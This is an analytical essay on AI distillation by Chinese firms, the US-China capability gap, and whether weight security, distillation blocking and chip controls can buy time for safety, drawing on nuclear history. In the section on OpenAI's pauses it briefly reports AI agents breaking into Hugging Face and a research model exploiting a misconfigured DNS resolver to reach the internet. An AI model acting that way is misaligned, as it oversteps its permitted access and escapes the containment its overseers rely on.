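*Distillation* means training one AI model on the outputs of another. A developer sends many questions to a strong model, collects the answers and trains its own model to respond similarly. This transfers some of the strong model's abilities, but not its weights or the methods used to produce the model. The developer must already have a capable model and the chips to train it.

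AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller ones. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model against its terms of use, often through false accounts. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a September advisory from three American security agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI), accuses six Chinese companies of doing this: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that since at least late 2024 these companies have taken billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They describe a grey market of intermediaries that hide where requests come from, and they call distillation the core of the companies' strategy.

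The advisory describes in detail which models and skills the companies targeted, but it is much vaguer about how much this helped. The agencies write that the companies see "significantly shorter AI development timelines" and lower costs, but they don't estimate in their summary how many months this saves. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data.

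Some of the details cannot be right as written. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. According to release dates compiled by the research group Epoch AI, R1 came out on 20 January 2025, but two of the twelve, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out that August and September. DeepSeek kept releasing new versions of V3 until December, so the agencies may have meant those. Their list for Moonshot also includes a small model whose weights OpenAI had released for anyone to use. These problems are a reason not to treat the lists as a precise record of what went into each model, but they do not undermine the main charge.

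Anthropic has published figures of its own, which SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* collects:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributes to it |
| --- | --- |
| Alibaba | more than 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | more than 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 |

SCSP, an American think tank that wants stronger protection for the country's lead, points out that nobody outside Anthropic has verified these counts and that they cover different periods. The counts also do not closely match how well each company's models rank. Alibaba's count is more than eight times Moonshot's, but Moonshot has the highest-ranked Chinese model. Distillation may still matter a great deal, because a few million well-chosen answers could be more useful than ten times as many carelessly chosen ones.

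China has responded by warning of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026). Alibaba has denied a separate allegation about chip supply, according to SCSP.

Independent writers mostly think distillation explains part of the Chinese progress. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, wants sanctions on companies that obtain access by fraud, so he has no reason to play the problem down, but he argues that distillation explains less than many people in Washington believe. He says it helps Chinese companies get started on step-by-step reasoning, but he attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 mainly to a change in how the company used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). He thinks stopping distillation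 would slow Chinese progress but not end it. SCSP also recognizes real Chinese engineering gains and warns that test scores alone cannot distinguish them from copying.

### Kimi K3 as a test

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight model, almost twice the size of DeepSeek's V4. Within a week the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions on Chinese companies that had built their models on "theft". The next day the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had built a platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model while evading detection. The September advisory also alleges that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

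Fable 5 came out on 9 June, only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3. Developers first train a model of this size on a huge amount of general text, and Moonshot had probably finished most of that training before Fable 5's release. Fable's answers could therefore have shaped only the last stages, in which developers teach a model to write software, solve mathematical problems or follow instructions. The advisory lists these same kinds of skill. Moonshot could also have used older American models earlier, and the agencies say it did.

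K3 did not reach the level of the model it allegedly copied. On Raschka's measure it was 95 days behind the best closed models when its weights came out, which made it roughly equal to an American model from April. SCSP gives a score of 158 for K3 and 163 for Fable 5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines more than 50 tests. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so the difference is worth:

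5 points ÷ 14 points a year ≈ 4 months

In a comparison Moonshot published on 35 tests, K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). A model that was only a copy of Fable 5 would be unlikely to beat it on a third of the tests. But Moonshot chose the tests, and a company can copy software skills from one model and mathematical skills from another.

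K3 therefore shows that a Chinese company could, with some American help, build a very large model and bring it within three or four months of the American leaders. Finding out how far behind K3 would have been without that help would require training the same model twice, once with answers from American models and once without them, and only Moonshot is in a position to do that. If distillation saved Moonshot three months, for example, K3 would otherwise have been about six months behind. The three months is only an illustration, because none of these sources estimates how much time distillation saved.

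### News that something can be done

Competitors also learn from each other's announcements and from rumours. They find out that something is feasible, or at least get a reason to look harder, but they don't learn how to do it.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. It kept the model from general use and started Project Glasswing, a programme to help defenders fix the flaws. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "fear-based marketing" in an interview. OpenAI soon expanded its trusted-access programme for cybersecurity, but that programme had been running since February. Ding concludes that one cannot tell from public records whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

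OpenAI's reaction to a rumour in September that year is much better documented, because the company described it. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard rumours on 1 September that two of the seven Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and it set its newest internal model to work on all the open ones. One of these, a long-standing question with a million-dollar prize, was whether a smooth fluid flow, as described by the Navier–Stokes equations, can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. When the model solved a related problem, OpenAI moved its effort to Navier–Stokes, and a group of about 10,000 AI agents worked on it at once. They proved, about 88 hours after the first agents started, that a flow can break down.

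An exaggerated rumour of success was enough to start OpenAI's own effort, which succeeded. "We were curious if ours could do it too," Altman wrote, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), which puts the cost in the millions of dollars. The rumour concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. OpenAI learned only after it had finished that they had solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity (internal friction).

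Buckmaster suspects that more than a rumour reached OpenAI. According to Scientific American, he alleges that the company turned to "forcing", a version of the problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid, after learning of the pair's work. The two had also been putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, for most of a year. OpenAI replies that it gave versions with and without a force to separate groups of agents, and that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. It says it cannot entirely rule out that anonymized data from the pair's sessions helped to improve its models. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams also relied heavily on a strategy developed by two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Publication, rumour and possibly user data may all have contributed, and outsiders cannot tell how much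 each one did.

The rumour probably saved OpenAI weeks at most. The company had begun training the new model on 28 August and was already seeing a leap in its mathematical ability, so it would very likely have tried famous problems soon. The speed of its response matters more. After Hiroshima, the Soviet Union needed four years to act on the news, mainly because it had to find uranium and build factories. OpenAI already had the model and the chips, and could redirect them within days. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, sees the same pattern in computer security, where a rumour of a flaw in a program can be enough for someone to set AI agents looking for it.

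This episode does not directly show that news shortens an AI lead, because it involved a proof about fluids rather than a method for building better AI. A rumour that a competitor had found a cheaper way to train models would be harder to act on, because testing a training method is slower and harder than checking a proof.

### How far behind are the Chinese models?

Estimates of the time gap compare slightly different things. Epoch AI compares Chinese models with American ones. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares open-weight models with closed ones from any country, as does Raschka. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives the most pessimistic figure for China.

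| Estimate | Date | Comparison | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Chinese and American | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Edwards and Emberson | January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed | 4 months on average |
| Raschka | 4 November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed, at release | 64 days |
| Ahmed | 27 November 2026 | Chinese and competitors | up to 9 months |
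| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed | 93 days |

The two figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro describe the same model. A lag grows with each day that passes until the follower releases a better model, so an estimate made just after a Chinese release will be smaller than one made just before the next.

The scores are also uncertain, so a lag quoted to the day is much less exact than it looks. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6, with a confidence interval (the range that probably contains the true value) from 148.4 to 159.3. Gemini 3 Pro, an American model, had passed 151.6 five months before Kimi K2.6 came out. But Kimi K2.6 could be anywhere from slightly ahead of the central score for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days later, to behind GPT-5, which was then eight months old. This range exaggerates the doubt somewhat, because errors in the tests probably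 affect all the models in similar ways.

Some analysts express the gap as a percentage, but these figures are close to useless for judging a lead because they depend on the scale of the test. Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro score 368 and 337 on the index that Raschka uses, a gap of 8 per cent. On another index from the same testing company, Artificial Analysis, they score 65 and 47, a gap of 28 per cent. Published figures also vary. Caixin Global (2026) reports a gap of 2.7 per cent from Stanford University's annual AI Index in April. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9 per cent in May and a record low of 6 per cent in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was around 3 per cent, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state-owned China Daily.

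The second pair of scores comes from *美国大模型为何再度领先?* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), by the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi (祁, 2026). At the end of October, Artificial Analysis added harder scientific and software tasks and more unpublished questions to this index. The same Kimi model ranked fourth in the world under the old version and now ranks twelfth. Qi thinks the new version is fairer because it tests whether a model can do long and difficult work.

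Private questions often show a larger gap, perhaps because developers train their models to do well on public ones. A commenter in the forum thread *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* interpreted an American government evaluation of DeepSeek this way, but added that a less charitable reader could object that the American government had found American models best on tests that only it can run.

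All these estimates leave out models that companies have built but not released. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem with a model that it described as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, then its best public one. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too. The actual lead is:

lead = lag between public models + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and 63 days later released Fable 5, which it described as a model of the same class. If an American company holds a model back for 63 days and a Chinese company releases its own at once, a public lag of 93 days means a lead of 156 days. Qi adds that the difference might grow because American companies increasingly use their AI models to help develop the next ones. They can use an unreleased model for this while their competitors cannot buy or distil it.

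In late 2026, the best Chinese models are an estimated three to five months behind the best American ones on public tests, and probably further behind on harder work and relative to unreleased models. In their article on pacing, tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that anyone who wants to use this lead for safety should ask how large it would be if the American companies slowed down. A follower that depends on distillation would have less to copy and would slow down too, while one that relies on its own research would catch up.

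### The controls in use

American companies and the government now try to protect the lead. Companies guard the weights of their best models against theft, but outsiders cannot easily tell how well this works.

There is more evidence about the effects of limiting access. While Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected users, competitors could not openly buy its answers. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled includes Fable 5 but not Mythos Preview. This is consistent with restricted access delaying copying, though Moonshot might have obtained answers from Mythos Preview without the agencies finding out. Once a model is on sale, the delay can be very short. According to SCSP, MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release. Regional restrictions seem to have barely slowed determined companies, since the intermediaries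 described in the advisory exist to get around such restrictions.

NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies counter distillation by looking for suspicious patterns of use, sharing what they find with one another, and subtly altering the answers they give to suspected copiers. The agencies also describe Chinese companies switching automatically to another route when one is blocked, and checking the quality of the answers they receive. These countermeasures may therefore do more to make distillation expensive than to reduce it. According to Martindale, a company can also get around them by buying records of other people's conversations with a model, without ever contacting the model's maker.

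There is little sign so far that the crackdown has widened the gap. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July, before the advisory, and its Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November, after it. Two releases are too few to show a trend, and Moonshot could have gathered much of the data for the second model before the countermeasures took effect. Chinese models fell in the Artificial Analysis ranking over the same months, but the tests also changed.

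Prosecutors can also charge people who steal trade secrets. In March 2024, the US Justice Department charged a Google engineer with copying confidential files about the company's AI data centres while secretly working with two Chinese companies. The copying had allegedly begun almost two years earlier. Prosecution may deter other thefts, but it cannot recover information that has already been passed on. In a field where the lead is a few months, it usually comes too late to protect the stolen secret.

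Export controls on advanced chips restrict a material rather than knowledge, much like the American attempt to buy up the world's uranium ore. A Chinese company that steals a method, or even a model's weights, still needs chips to use it. The shortage of chips shows in the amount of computation used for training. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and that GPT-5, released three months earlier, took about 66 × 10^24, or sixteen times as many. It labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. The two models scored 145 and 150, so Moonshot came fairly close with a small fraction of the computation.

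Distillation may help explain how Chinese companies manage with fewer chips. An American model's answers are partly the product of computing that the American company paid for, so a Chinese company that trains on them can reach a given level of performance with fewer chips of its own. If so, a failure to stop distillation would make chip controls less effective, and vice versa. But Qi credits the Chinese companies' better algorithms and more efficient training, which the chip shortage gave them a strong reason to develop. Ahmed links the possible nine-month lag to both the chip controls and the crackdown on distillation, and nobody has yet worked out how much each contributes.

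## Can controls on AI knowledge buy time for safety?

Guarding weights, blocking distillation and restricting chip exports give the leader time for safety work only if five conditions hold:

- The protected knowledge is a bottleneck for rivals.
- Rivals will not soon rediscover it.
- The control slows rivals more than it slows its holder.
- The holder's silence does not make rivals hurry.
- The holder spends the time gained on safety.

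### Is the protected knowledge a bottleneck?

The Soviet Union had a good description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945 but could not use it until it had plutonium. A shortage of chips limits the value of a stolen AI training method in the same way. Chips may be a better bottleneck than uranium was. Soviet prospectors eventually found uranium ore in the mountains of eastern Germany, but a country without advanced chips has to smuggle them, rent them abroad or learn to make them.

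The comparison fails for stolen weights, which a thief with enough chips can use immediately. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which argues against racing to build superintelligence, warns that such a theft could close a gap quickly and at little cost. Weights are therefore the most urgent thing to protect. They are probably also easier to protect than methods, because they are stored in enormous files that the company can identify, while an engineer can memorize a training method and leave with it.

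### How soon would rivals find it anyway?

The Soviet centrifuge design stayed ahead of American work for several years, partly because few capable people elsewhere were looking for it. The plutonium route stayed secret from German physicists for only about two months because they were looking for it. AI methods seem closer to the plutonium case. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

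The American companies also hide their methods from one another, yet the gaps between them are narrow. This suggests that none of them has a decisive secret that the others could not rediscover. The narrow gaps do not prove that the secrets are worthless, though. The companies might have different secrets of about equal value, in which case a thief who stole from all of them could combine the methods and overtake each one.

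Unlike the bomb, AI is also a commercial product that millions of people use. Rivals learn what a new model can do on the day it goes on sale, and they can start training their own models on its answers. Once a company releases a model, it can no longer hide that the model's new abilities are feasible.

### What do controls cost the leader?

In the Second World War, long secrecy orders reduced later inventions by American firms without government research contracts, but not by firms that could share secret work with military suppliers. An AI company's own researchers can still use its weights and methods, so ordinary secrecy should not slow them much, but stricter measures would. Katzke and Futerman note that cutting computers off from outside networks and watching staff closely would be expensive and might put off the best researchers.

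Unlike the Manhattan Project, which had no customers, an AI company that withholds a model immediately gives up sales that would help pay for its next one. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic held its Mythos model back for four months and turned away companies under Chinese control. Withholding a model may delay the company's research very little, because its own staff can keep using it. If the model speeds up their research, withholding it could even lengthen the company's lead. But outside researchers who might have found faults in the model lose access to it, which is bad for safety.

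### Does silence make rivals hurry?

Georgy Flerov inferred that America had an atomic bomb programme from the lack of published papers. AI companies, by contrast, sell their models and announce test scores, so rivals know roughly how capable each company's models were a few months ago. Rivals therefore learn nothing new when a company hides its weights and training methods, and they have little extra reason to hurry.

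Hidden progress inside the companies is more likely to alarm rivals. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic says it meets its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. A rival that reads this has a reason to hurry but cannot see how far ahead Anthropic's unreleased models are.

A secret government project would make this worse. Katzke and Futerman doubt the United States could conceal one from China, because energy use, supply chains and researchers' movements would reveal it. China would then know the project existed but not how close it was to success. American analysts faced a similar problem in the late 1950s, when they knew the Soviet Union had tested a long-range missile and predicted hundreds more that it never built.

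### A calculation in months

On public tests, the best Chinese models are about three to five months behind the best American ones, so a reasonable starting figure for the lead is four months. The time available for safety is then:

time for safety = (current lead + delay to rival − delay to leader) × share of the lead spent on safety

Nobody has measured how much AI controls delay rivals, so the delays below are guesses. In the weak case, companies block some distillation, but determined rivals get around the restrictions. In the strong case, companies also keep their weights and methods from leaking, and chip controls work well.

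| | Weak controls | Strong controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current lead | 4 months | 4 months |
| Delay to rival | 1 month | 6 months |
| Delay to leader | 0.5 months | 2 months |
| New lead | 4.5 months | 8 months |
| Time for safety if the leader spends a tenth of the lead | 0.45 months | 0.8 months |
| Time for safety if the leader spends half of the lead | 2.25 months | 4 months |

The share of its lead that the leader spends on safety matters most. Strong controls give less than twice as much time for safety work as weak ones, but spending half the lead instead of a tenth gives five times as much. A leader with weak controls that spends half its lead on safety gets nearly three times as much safety work done as one with strong controls that spends a tenth. This comparison does not depend on the assumed current lead of four months. If the current lead is 12 months, the top of Amodei's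 range, a leader with strong controls that spends a tenth of its lead on safety still gets only 1.6 months of safety work.

The calculation leaves out two complications. First, an American company's nearest rival is usually another American company, and controls aimed at China don't lengthen its lead over that rival. American companies can therefore use the months in the table only if they slow down together. Second, as tilmanr and Schaeffer note, a follower that copies the leader slows down when the leader does. If a quarter of the follower's progress comes from copying, a leader that stops for four months loses only three months of its lead. Blocking distillation weakens this effect, because a rival that has learned to manage without American models will keep going at full speed during an American pause.

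### OpenAI's pauses

The United States spent much of its atomic monopoly making more and better bombs. In 2026 the leading AI companies began to spend some of their time on safety, though often after something had gone wrong.

In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for greater caution. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and early tests suggested that OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. By September, Altman was discussing a voluntary pause with staff. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that he wanted to coordinate it with rivals but that agreement might be hard to reach.

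An accident then forced OpenAI to act alone. On 20 September, a research model exploited a misconfigured DNS resolver, a service that looks up internet addresses, to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, when it had finished investigating and strengthened its defences, according to *OpenAI自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). The company says it can now stop any model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

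During the pause, OpenAI also delayed releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing its tasks, and the company had to weigh this against the risk of unauthorized behaviour.

### Anthropic's six weeks

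In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training, on general text) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. No incident had prompted the decision, and Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

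Anthropic is also moving more than 100 people to alignment, security and safeguards, including several of its most senior capabilities researchers. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. According to Constantin, the company has repaired over 18,000 security weaknesses in its own systems. So it is using part of the time to protect the lead itself. Better security also improves safety, because a thief could run a stolen model without Anthropic's safeguards.

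The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that the delay will barely slow the race. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the group's model it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the model because it applies to every new AI system. If AI companies used it throughout the period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that all these figures are very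 uncertain.

How much of the lead these pauses used depends on how one counts. Anthropic's six weeks are a third of a four-month lead (about 122 days) and OpenAI's 11 days about a tenth, but two to three days are only about 2 per cent. The delay still gives Anthropic's security staff six more weeks before they have a new set of weights to protect, which is a good trade if it uses only a few days of the lead. But it gives much less protection against dangers from existing models or from research that continues in the meantime.

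Outsiders also cannot easily check what Anthropic would have done otherwise. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether the company might be between training runs and calling it a pause. The transfer of senior researchers is somewhat better evidence of a real change, because the company gives up other research they could have done.

### Did a lead make the pauses possible?

OpenAI probably did not need a lead over its rivals to pause in September. It paused because a model had got past a security barrier, and a company with a rival only a month behind would also have had good reason to stop and find out how. A lead may have made it easier to stay paused for 11 days, but there is no direct evidence of this.

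The case for Anthropic is stronger. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei has argued that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggests that the crackdown on distillation made the leading companies less worried about China catching up. If so, a control on knowledge did help buy time for safety, but this is a guess about Anthropic's motives.

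Amodei mentioned the narrow gaps to show how much Anthropic stood to lose by delaying, which suggests that the company acted despite its small lead over its American rivals. It had earlier seen little value in stopping alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a commentary on Amodei's September essay, Downes (2026) quotes a company statement that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating wider deliberation. OpenAI's slowdown that autumn may have reduced how much Anthropic stood to lose. Like a longer lead, a rival's restraint can free time for safety, and it does not require secrecy.

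### The case for locking down the leaders

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for strict security in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to give its owner "a decisive military advantage", and wants American laboratories to protect weights and methods as closely as military secrets. He argues that a leader with a year or two's lead could slow down at the most dangerous moment, while one only a month or two ahead could not. Anthropic has made a similar case for a longer lead. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that the company asked for tighter export controls in July because unauthorized distillation was helping Chinese companies catch up quickly.

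Aschenbrenner is right that a leader needs a lead over its rivals to have time for safety. But his argument gives the leader a reason to protect that lead and no particular reason to use it for safety. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader takes fewer precautions when enmity is high, as it is among people who think a rival's victory would be a catastrophe. A government that accepted strict security for Aschenbrenner's reasons might therefore be unwilling to slow down later.

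Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. Amodei is more optimistic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and he rejects a full stop partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Controls could provide enough time if a few months of careful work are sufficient, but if the work takes ten years, even the strong controls in the table would supply only a few per cent of the time.

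Protecting weights is worthwhile even if Lifland is right. It keeps dangerous models away from criminals as well as rival states, and it would help enforce any future international agreement.

### If secrecy works, will a rival attack?

Katzke and Futerman think that strict security could cause a war. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If China can steal the American work, the United States gains no lead. If China cannot, it faces a technology that might disable its nuclear deterrent, and it may attack data centres or chip factories before the project is finished. A highly centralized and secure project would also be easier to destroy.

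They see three ways a country could race and still avoid war. Its rivals might not understand what is at stake, but then there is no race to win. It might hide how close it is to success, which they consider unlikely. Or its rivals might think they can still win, but that requires a close race, which leaves the leader no time for safety.

The argument is persuasive if its assumptions hold, but it treats theft as either possible or impossible. With partial security, a rival could get some of the leader's knowledge late, remain six months behind and still hope to catch up. That lead would be long enough for some safety work but perhaps not frightening enough to justify a war. Katzke and Futerman also acknowledge that gradual progress would probably give nobody a decisive advantage, and so far the leading AI companies have been only months apart.

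Nuclear history gives little support to the prediction that a country behind in AI would attack the leader's programme. The states that attacked a rival's nuclear programme were usually ahead of it. The Allies bombed a plant that made heavy water for Germany, and Israel already had nuclear weapons when it bombed Iraq's reactor. The Soviet Union did not attack American plants during the American monopoly. The Soviet case is weak evidence, however, because the Soviets had no good way to reach those plants, and a few dozen atomic bombs threatened them less than superintelligence might threaten China.

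Katzke and Futerman propose that both countries hold back and check on each other. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Holding back is then the better choice for a country when the chance *p* that its rival will also hold back is high enough:

10 × p > 2 × p + 1 × (1 − p)

p > 1/9, or about 11 per cent

The payoffs in this example are invented, and a government that valued winning more would need much more confidence in its rival's restraint. But the example shows how secrecy can do harm even when it delays a rival, because a country that cannot see what its rival is doing has less reason to expect it to hold back.

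### The case for openness

Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) distinguishes between kinds of openness. Publishing source code and scientific results would spread benefits sooner, but it could also make the race so close near the end that any company using a safety method that slowed it down would fall behind. Openness about safety techniques and about a developer's goals looks more clearly beneficial. On this view, a leader should publish what makes models safer and withhold what makes them more capable.

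Amodei's "Race to the Top" rests partly on the same idea. When Anthropic publishes a safety method, other companies can adopt it, and job candidates who praise a responsible practice push Anthropic's competitors to match it. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic also makes its competitors race faster by staying near the front, and that the standard it sets is still far too low.

Safety and capability are also hard to separate. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to customers, including military ones. Companies could still share test procedures and accounts of accidents, which reveal less about how to build a better model. Concealing accidents can keep others from learning about dangers they share. Engineers with waste tanks similar to the one that exploded at Mayak learned of the explosion almost twenty years late.

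Other critics object to what secrecy does inside the leading country. Zaidi and Dafoe studied early proposals to control the atomic bomb and concluded, as Hatz reports, that secrecy can severely damage an organization's deliberation and undermine the trust that cooperation needs. Katzke and Futerman add that a secret project would give a few people enormous power without public oversight. These objections apply to hiding a project's existence, aims and risks. They give much less reason to publish a model's weights, and a company can let independent inspectors see its work without showing it to rivals.

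### Where the nuclear analogy fails

Hatz collects several objections to drawing lessons for AI from nuclear weapons. AI has uses throughout the economy, private groups develop it, experts disagree about how dangerous it is, and its progress is fast and hard to predict. AI is also hard to detect because it is digital. Katzke and Futerman, however, think a superintelligence project would be hard to hide. Both can be right, because a large data centre is easy to see from the outside but a stolen file is hard to detect. Inspectors still cannot tell from a data centre's size whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

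Hatz replies that comparing the two technologies can be useful even where they differ, because finding that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson. This argument works well for the five conditions, since nuclear history helps analysts decide which questions to ask about a secret. But they cannot estimate the number of months in the table from that history.

Diplomacy may be easier when neither side dominates. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control in 1946 because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and saw an advantage in stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls,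 so his proposal could meet the same objection. A hotline for reporting AI incidents would not require either country to give up its position, and Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps towards one with China.
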